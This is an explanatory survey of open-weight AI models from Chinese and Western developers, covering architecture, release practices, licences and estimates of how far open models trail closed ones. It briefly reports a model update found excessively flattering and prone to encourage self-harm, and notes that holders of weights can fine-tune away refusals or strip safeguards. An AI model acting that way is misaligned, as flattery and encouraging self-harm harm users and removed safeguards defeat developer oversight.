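# Open-weight AI models from China and the West: capability, openness, agents and safety

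## What an open-weight model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Many of the best-known AI systems are closed. Customers of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text to a server and get text back, but cannot download the model. Open-weight models from Chinese developers include DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributors, describes Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open weights since January 2025. It estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

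Running a model requires more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input. It defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that customers use through a text box. That procedure may involve one or more language models, with processing before and after, and customers cannot tell which part produced a given answer.

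### How developers make a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token in a text into a list of numbers, passes the lists through dozens of layers of weights, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the weights, over trillions of examples, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

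*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives an unusually full account of the process for a family of six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Its pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, and most of the computing power. Pretraining produces a base model, which has most of the knowledge and language ability of the finished product but only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions.

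Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts in a loop with tools). The K2 Team trained five copies of its flagship by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction-following combined with declining to answer when appropriate. Each copy practised on tasks in a setting that suited its subject, such as one with a search engine or a simulated customer. An automatic check scored the results, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour whatever had succeeded. The team then combined the five copies into one model and trained it one last time on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days, and the demonstrations came to about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the pretraining volume. Pretraining is therefore the expensive part, and anyone who downloads the weights gets it already done.

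The line between the two stages is blurry. Between them, the K2 Team ran "mid-training" on another 1.9 trillion tokens, using the same next-token objective but with data that already included instruction-following and records of agents at work. Some models that developers publish as "base" were probably trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

Developers can also train several models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes, examines OLMo 3 7B, a small American model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) after each stage of training. They made one version for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and a third trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, without demonstrations. When a developer publishes the base checkpoint, outsiders can start from a model that doesn't yet reflect the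 developer's decisions about how the assistant should behave.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Most of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts instead. In most of their layers, many smaller parallel blocks, called experts, replace one large block, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The K2-Horizon flagship has 192 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one that is always on. The "375B-A23B" in its full name means that it has 375 billion parameters in total, of which 23 billion are active for each token.

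Let $S$ be the parameters that every token passes through, $E$ the size of one expert summed over all layers, $n$ the number of experts and $k$ the number the router picks. Then

$$\text{total} = S + nE, \qquad \text{active} = S + kE.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an early French model with 8 experts, 2 of which are active for each token. It has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active, which implies about 5.7 billion per expert and about 1.7 billion shared. Mixtral needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but it needs enough memory for all 47 billion because the next token may use any expert.

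A model apparently loses little by leaving most of its weights idle. The K2 Team trained a dense model of 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 36 billion on the same data. The mixture-of-experts model came within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark with one-seventh as many active parameters. It also had a new attention design, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. Developers have applied the idea to much larger models. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

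### How a language model takes images

A language model accepts only lists of numbers, so an image must first be converted into that form. Moonshot's report on *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the usual three components. A vision encoder, which is a small neural network, divides the image into patches, arranges them in a row and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes image and text together in one sequence. For video, the Kimi encoder processes frames in groups of four and averages each group, so a clip takes up a quarter of the space it otherwise would in the sequence.

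Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 401 million parameters for the encoder, about one in 7,000 of the total. Once the encoder has processed a picture, nearly everything Kimi K3 can do with it depends on the language model.

### What the holder of the weights can do

Someone who has a model's weights has a file they can use in any way their hardware and the licence allow, while a customer of a closed service can only send inputs and pay for outputs.

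The most obvious use of an open-weight model is to run it privately. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and an office without a reliable connection can work offline. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out that open weights also give users a base that no provider can change or withdraw.

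Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine its internal workings. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, often needs the parameters and the intermediate values of the calculation, and ordinary access to a closed model provides neither. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

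Fine-tuning means training a model further on one's own examples, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they choose the method and can turn customers down. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without asking the developer, and can train it to stop refusing requests as easily as teach it new vocabulary.

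Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. The K2-Horizon flagship takes up 758 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would need roughly a quarter of that at four bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with four-bit weights from early in post-training, but its 2.8 trillion weights still take up about 1.4 terabytes.

Holders can also merge models that derive from the same base. The weights of such models correspond one to one, so a holder can combine them number by number, without further training, and often get a model with the skills of both. The K2 Team merged its five specialist models this way in a few minutes, and the result kept most of what each had gained. Finally, holders can share their modified models, so a capable group's work is available to people who could not have done it themselves.

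Weights alone do not let anyone rebuild the model with a different data mixture, training objective or architecture. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report that argues for fully open search agents, warns of a "dead end" for organisations that rely on fine-tuning successive outside releases, because the developer may stop publishing or change the terms. These organisations could still train the last checkpoint further, but they could not build its successor.

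### What the developer gives up

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch how people use it, check who they are, ban some of them, patch the model quickly and switch it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others hold. Anyone who runs a copy can also leave out the filters that the developer placed around the model.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version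 and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Mistakenly withholding a model therefore only delays its release, while mistakenly publishing it is permanent. The framework's account carries some weight because the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

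The contrast with closed models slightly overstates how well their providers can prevent misuse. Tse and colleagues note that providers see little of what their customers do downstream, and that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models. Still, a provider that discovers the abuse can act on it.

### Open weights, open source and the steps between

People often call open-weight models "open source", and developers encourage this. Moonshot described Kimi K2.5 as open-source although it released only the post-trained checkpoint, but it called Kimi K3 "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, also publishes the Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the parameters, the complete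 code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must still describe them in full. A release that contains only weights does not meet this definition, however permissive its licence.

K2-Horizon gives an idea of how much there is to publish:

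| Part | What it lets outsiders do | K2-Horizon release |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run, fine-tune, compress, merge and share the finished model | Six models |
| Base and intermediate checkpoints | Redo post-training; see what each stage changed | 380 checkpoints |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from; try another mixture | 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, with pipelines to regenerate later-stage data |
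| Code | Repeat the training and the tests | 17 repositories |
| Recipe | Reproduce a run or vary it | A detailed report and logs of 58 runs |

Few developers release fully open models, and these have tended to score below the best open-weight ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model led fully open models of its size but scored a few points below strong open-weight competitors on mathematics and code. K2-Horizon's flagship came closer. Compared with four open-weight models from about the same time, it ranked first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks and fell behind mainly on expert-level science.

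Developers can publish or withhold many parts of a model separately, so "open" and "closed" are too few categories. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a scale of six levels, which is still used. At the closed end, a developer keeps everything in-house, as Google did with its image generator Imagen. The next level is staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months, and studied the risks between releases. Hosted access lets people use a model through an app or website, and access through a programming interface lets them build it into their own software. Open-weight models are at the downloadable level, where the developer still withholds parts such as the training data. At the fully open level, the developer withholds nothing. Each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier but control harder.

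Staged release is hard to place on the scale because it is a schedule rather than a degree of access. It also works only if the weights don't leak early. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing it, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

In Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022, large companies kept their powerful models closed, and most language models towards the open end had fewer than 6 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has more than 450 times that number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a finer scale of openness, with seven levels, that separates fully open releases from those whose licences restrict use. It classes BLOOM, a multilingual model that Solaiman had counted as fully open, as restricted.

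How openly a model is released does not determine who can use it. Solaiman (2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility: downloadable weights are useless to someone who lacks the hardware, interface or skills to run them, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach a mass public.

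## Who publishes model weights, and on what terms

Meta did more than any other company to make downloadable language models common. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at its release had to ask for permission, but only a handful of Meta's largest rivals were that big. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it among several open-weight flagships that trailed the best closed models by roughly two to six months.

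Another of these was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Gul (2026) recounts in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Few people had heard of the company before R1 contributed to a trillion-dollar fall in American technology shares. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work with hardly any conditions. It also expressly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation that Meta's early Llama licences had forbidden.

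Other Chinese model families already existed or soon followed. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, publishes Qwen. Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, publishes GLM, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI publishes Kimi. Gul describes dozens of other companies building competitive models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

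Western open-weight models come from a more mixed group. Mistral is a French start-up. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes OLMo and publishes everything needed to rebuild it. Google publishes Gemma, and the chip maker Nvidia publishes Nemotron together with much of its training data. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, makes Inkling. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as the company's first open-weight model developed in-house.

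The table sets four flagships from the second half of 2026 beside earlier releases from the main families.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters (total / active) | Image input | Licence | Published besides the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | July 2024 | 405B / all | No | Llama 3.1 Community License | Base checkpoint |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 671B / 37B | No | MIT | Base checkpoint |
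| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba, China | April 2025 | 235B / 22B | No | Apache 2.0 | Base checkpoints of smaller Qwen3 models only |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2025 | 1T / 32B | No | Modified MIT | Base checkpoint |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, China | July 2025 | 355B / 32B | No | MIT | Base checkpoint |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117B / 5.1B | No | Apache 2.0 | No base checkpoint |
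| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI, US | November 2025 | 32B / all | No | Apache 2.0 | Base checkpoint, data and training code |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | 675B / 41B | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Base checkpoint |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 27 July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Yes | Kimi K3 License | Technical report, three training-infrastructure tools |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 15 October 2026 | 816B / 42B | Yes | Muse Model License | Model card, fine-tuning code |
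| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Yes | Moonshot's own, with a hosting clause | Technical blog post |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December 2026 | 1.1T / 55B | No | Amazon's own, with a hosting clause | Model card |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that don't limit who may use the work or how much they may earn from it. All four flagships from late 2026 have licences written by their developers. There are other current models. In its own tests, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven open-weight rivals, including GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4, Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that the comparison left out DeepSeek.

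### How openness has moved within families

Many developers publish smaller models and sell access to the largest. Google publishes Gemma but keeps its Gemini models closed. In 2025, Alibaba published Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss two days before releasing GPT-5, a stronger closed model.

Meta has changed course twice. After the open-weight Llama models, it built a new family, Muse, and at first offered the Muse Spark models only as a service. In October 2026 it released the weights of one of them as Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) presents this as a qualified reversal. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the released model is the existing Muse Spark 1.2. AiSeek's *Meta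 Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that Meta had launched the more capable Muse Wonder on the Monday of the same week, but Meta did not release that model's weights.

Mistral, by contrast, has made its Large models more open over time. It became known in 2023 for small models released under Apache 2.0, then sold its first Large model only as a service in 2024. It published the weights of the second Large model for research use and released those of the third under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. A developer that closes its best model may therefore open a later one, but users can't count on it.

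Moonshot still publishes its best models, but customers of its own service get them first. It offered Kimi K3 through its website and API (programming interface) from 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was 12 days. On launch day, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model was not yet open-weight and that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day.

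During the interval, Moonshot is the model's only seller, just when interest is highest. Others can also examine the model before the release becomes irreversible. TechInformed reports that American and British government testers assessed K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. However, a delay improves safety only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release when the results are bad. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

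Developers have become less consistent about publishing base checkpoints. DeepSeek published the base model it trained R1 from, and Moonshot published one for K2 but not for K2.5. Alibaba published base checkpoints for most of the smaller Qwen3 models but not for the largest, and OpenAI published none for gpt-oss. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions neither a base checkpoint nor training data, although it directs developers to software for training the finished model further.

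One reason to withhold a base checkpoint may be weak demand. The Hugging Face collection for *Kimi K2* lists about 4,700 downloads for the base checkpoint and 96,300 for the first assistant version, or about one for every 20. The people who want a base checkpoint are mostly researchers and other developers, and a developer may not want to help its rivals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and reports gains in every domain. A rival that had K3's base checkpoint could try the same thing without having to undo the choices Moonshot made in post-training.

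Some developers now publish tools instead of training data. Moonshot released K3's weights with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). These help engineers build their own large models, but they do not reveal what Moonshot trained K3 on.

### The Kimi K3 licence

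Moonshot AI published K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Anyone could host the model and sell access to it without paying Moonshot.

Under the K3 licence, Moonshot AI likewise lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model free of charge, and it keeps the branding rule with the new name. The licence adds a condition for "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access to a language model for inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The typical case is selling access through an API. The term doesn't cover finished products in which the model powers particular features, or services that only relay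 requests to models that others host.

A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or one of its affiliates runs a Model-as-a-Service business, and the company and its affiliates together have earned more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

All revenue counts toward the limit, whatever its source, so a cloud company that earns $25 million a year is over it even if only $1 million comes from access to models. The definition of the Model-as-a-Service business covers language models in general, so it includes a company that has so far hosted only other developers' models. A company over the limit needs the agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, which on a plain reading includes building a customer-support chatbot.

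A start-up with $5 million in sales can host K3 for free, but Moonshot's condition applies if its sales pass $20 million or a large group buys it. Meta's limit in the Llama 2 licence applied only to companies that already had more than 700 million users when the model came out, so a smaller company could later grow past that number without having to ask Meta for permission.

Most other users are unaffected. A software company with $50 million in revenue can build K3 into its accounting program without an agreement, because its customers use a feature of the program and don't control the model. Internal use is exempt from both the hosting rule and the branding rule, whatever the company's size, as long as no third party can access the model, its outputs or its capabilities. A bank could therefore run K3 as a coding assistant for its own staff. Customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products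 or its certified partners are exempt too.

The hosting rule applies to the companies through which most people will use the model. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run 2.8 trillion parameters on their own hardware. The newsletter Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

The licence sets no price for the separate agreement, so Moonshot can negotiate one with each host. Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to three people interviewed by Reuters and cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. They had not reached an agreement at that point. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would be $4.50. Moonshot has reportedly signed similar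 deals with smaller cloud companies.

This may explain the prices that Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. On the day the weights came out, seven companies already offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Competing hosts of an MIT-licensed model can cut their prices close to the cost of computing, but a host that owes the developer a share has less room to do so. The prices might also match just because K3 costs everyone about the same to run, or because hosts had not yet had time to compete.

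Willison credits Moonshot for not calling K3 "open source". Lv's report and NVIDIA's K3 page are less accurate, and both describe the licence as a modified MIT licence, a label that Moonshot dropped after K2. A cloud company that relied on this description could miss the hosting rule. The change does not apply to K2, so people who prefer its terms can still use it.

### The American licences

Amazon's licence for Ergo has a similar rule. According to KIberblick, companies that host models for others need a separate contract once their group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. Moonshot had already set the same threshold for companies that host K3, including Amazon. Companies that use Ergo only inside their own products need no contract, and Amazon does not require them to display its name.

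Amazon regulates the use of Ergo much more closely than Moonshot regulates the use of K3. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law and contains no list of forbidden uses. The Ergo licence comes with an acceptable-use policy that prohibits fraud, attacking other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, the policy requires human oversight, testing and notice to the application's users. Amazon says it has not designed or tested Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. The licence also forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data, which Amazon evidently wants to keep private. Unlike the early Llama licences, the Ergo licence has no rule about training other models on its outputs.

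Such rules work best against companies that have a reputation and assets to lose. KIberblick found variants of Ergo on Hugging Face one day after the release, with the safeguards removed in breach of the licence. Amazon can sue the makers if it can identify them, but it cannot recall copies others have downloaded. The hosting rule is easier to enforce because a company has to advertise a hosting service to sell it. The new licences therefore protect the developers' revenue better than they prevent misuse.

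Meta says only that the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" and that many developers can use the model for free, which implies that some cannot.

### Why companies publish

Companies that give away expensive flagship models usually expect to gain something else. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends a 2024 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as one of the clearest explanations. Zuckerberg argued that Meta lost little by publishing its models because its business did not depend on selling access to them. He said Meta would gain if outside developers improved Llama and built tools for it, and if no competitor could control the technology that Meta's products needed. Widely available free models also limit what rivals can charge for theirs.

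Amazon and Nvidia have a more direct interest in publishing weights, because people need computers to run the models they download. Amazon says it released Ergo because customers wanted the control to run a model on their own hardware or train it on their own data. The release gives them that control, but it also gives them a reason to buy from Amazon. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo is available through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and that a much faster "Turbo" mode runs on Amazon's own chips. Customers can take the weights elsewhere, but another large cloud company needs Amazon's consent to host them.

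Open weights help a little-known company reach users it could not otherwise win. Many foreign businesses will not send confidential documents to a server in China, but some will run a Chinese model on machines they control. KIberblick still expects some companies to choose Ergo because their compliance rules favour an American supplier over a Chinese one, even though they could run either model privately. Supporting a wide range of hardware also makes a model available to more users. Huawei announced that its Ascend chips would run K3.1 Pro, which matters to Chinese customers who have trouble getting Nvidia chips.

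Publishing also helps companies recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open source was more cultural than commercial, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. An employer that publishes its models and methods can offer engineers that recognition.

The Chinese government has also encouraged open source, which it mentioned in its 2021 five-year plan. It is hard to say how much this explains companies' decisions to publish weights. They would have strong commercial reasons without it, especially in the crowded market that Gul describes, where a new company with a good model has to stand out among dozens of others. The government's approval probably makes the decision easier, but companies do not always publish their best work. Alibaba, for example, kept its largest Qwen3 model closed.

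### Why companies hold back

A company has less incentive to publish a model's weights once it wants to sell the model itself. Zuckerberg's argument depended on Meta having another business. By 2026 Meta was offering developers access to Muse models through its own API, and free copies of the best Muse model would compete with that service. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on its models, instead cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

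The two explanations are compatible. A stronger model can do more damage if misused, and it is also worth more to the company that controls it. Since both reasons favour withholding the same model, it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which one mattered more. If a developer withheld a model that had little commercial value, or published a valuable one after tests had cleared it, that would be evidence that safety decided the matter. Muse Spark Open is a weak example of the second case, because Meta had a stronger model to sell by the time it published the weights. Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publication and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework.

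In the same announcement, Meta explains the release by saying "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Its conduct that week is inconsistent with this statement but consistent with the more modest claim in the title, that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model to date. Ergo overtook it within seven weeks.

Moonshot's conduct matches its words more closely. It presents K3.1 Pro as an advance in "open intelligence", and it published the weights of its most capable model on schedule. Willison's post on the launch cites an independent index on which only one closed model scored higher, so K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the idea that companies publish only what they can no longer sell. Moonshot kept a claim on the revenue of large hosts. This arrangement may let a developer continue publishing its best models when it would otherwise have to withhold them,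 provided that the hosts agree to pay and customers do not switch to a model with an MIT licence.

The arrangement does nothing to prevent misuse, because anyone can still download the weights. Moonshot tried to address misuse by changing the model rather than restricting access to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab addressed the same problem in a July 2026 essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Lambert recommends for its account of how to publish powerful models while taking safety seriously.

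## How far open models trail closed ones

Developers who publish a model's weights usually compare it with the best closed models on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) they choose. Outsiders have tried to measure the gap more neutrally. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread is due to differences in method.

Most of them start from the same formula:

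$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

Here $D$ is the day an open model's weights appear, and $T$ is the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

Raschka applied the formula in December 2026 to the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, and Ergo's weights came out on 1 December, so the lag was 175 days.

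By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The best open model's current lag uses today's date for $D$, while $T$ stays fixed until a better open model appears. The lag therefore grows by one day every day and drops when a better open model is released. An estimate from launch week will be lower than one made a month later, and an average over all days will be higher than an average over release days.

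The formula does not account for how much closed models have improved since $T$. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on 3 December with a score of 368. If it had scored 340, K3.1 Pro's lag would still have been 93 days.

$D$ also includes any time the developer sold the model before publishing its weights. This period was 12 of the 64 days for K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot had a product at that level after 52 days. For Muse Spark Open, the period was 71 days.

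### How many benchmarks become one score

A benchmark can separate stronger models from weaker ones for a few years at most, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this for 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It amounts to fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

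$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-d_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit all known results.

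The estimate works because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If several models have been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then put a model tested only on the new benchmark on the same scale as one tested only on the old benchmark, without anyone setting the difficulties by hand.

The units are arbitrary, set by Epoch AI's choice to fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Each new result can shift old scores slightly. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 159.4 in Epoch's data in May 2026 and 161.7 in September, so it is unwise to subtract scores from different editions.

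Ten points also may not mean the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. That is a good reason to prefer lags in months, because $D - T$ depends only on which model scored higher and doesn't change if the scale is stretched or squeezed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, uses a simpler curve but applies it to individual questions. CAISI (2026) gives the probability that model $i$ solves question $j$ as $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)})$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the question's difficulty. It gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 400 points on its published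 scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

### The estimates and their methods

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. In May 2026, it put the average for that year so far at four months, or 8 ECI points. CAISI estimated the same month that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight months. A spring 2026 comparison on 17 individual benchmarks found a much longer lag on private tests, whose questions are not public. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that recent leading open models trailed by two to three and a half months in June. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates a lag of about six months for one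 of those models.

| Estimate | What it compares | When an open model counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models since 2023, on ECI | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 months on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models on each day of 2026, on ECI | Ahead in at least 5% of resampled data | 4 months on average |
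| Spring 2026 comparison | First open and closed models past each score, on 17 benchmarks | Reaches the same score threshold | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Similar fitted capability | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, on the Intelligence Index | Equal or higher score | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | Similar fitted capability | About 6 months |
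| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, on the Progress Index | Equal or higher score | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models at its release on 24 April 2026 vary greatly with the method. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old, and yaroslavvb found a lag of 2.2 months, the shortest in that series. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

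Epoch AI's data support CAISI on V4 Pro. The model has an ECI of 149.2, and the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, in August 2025. But V4 Pro was probably not the best open model available, because four days earlier Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0. The first closed model to score above 151.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, so K2.6 was only five months behind. The two open models' scores differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error, but their lags differ by more than three months because the top closed score hardly rose between August and November 2025. The lag for any single model can jump like this, which is a good reason to average over several.

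CAISI also differs from the others in comparing American models with Chinese ones, whether open or closed, rather than open models with closed ones. The two comparisons usually give similar results because the leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese models are mostly open. However, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored higher on ECI in May 2026 than any open model then available.

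### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that speed, the 8-point gap from May 2026 corresponds to

$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months},$$

yet Epoch reported four.

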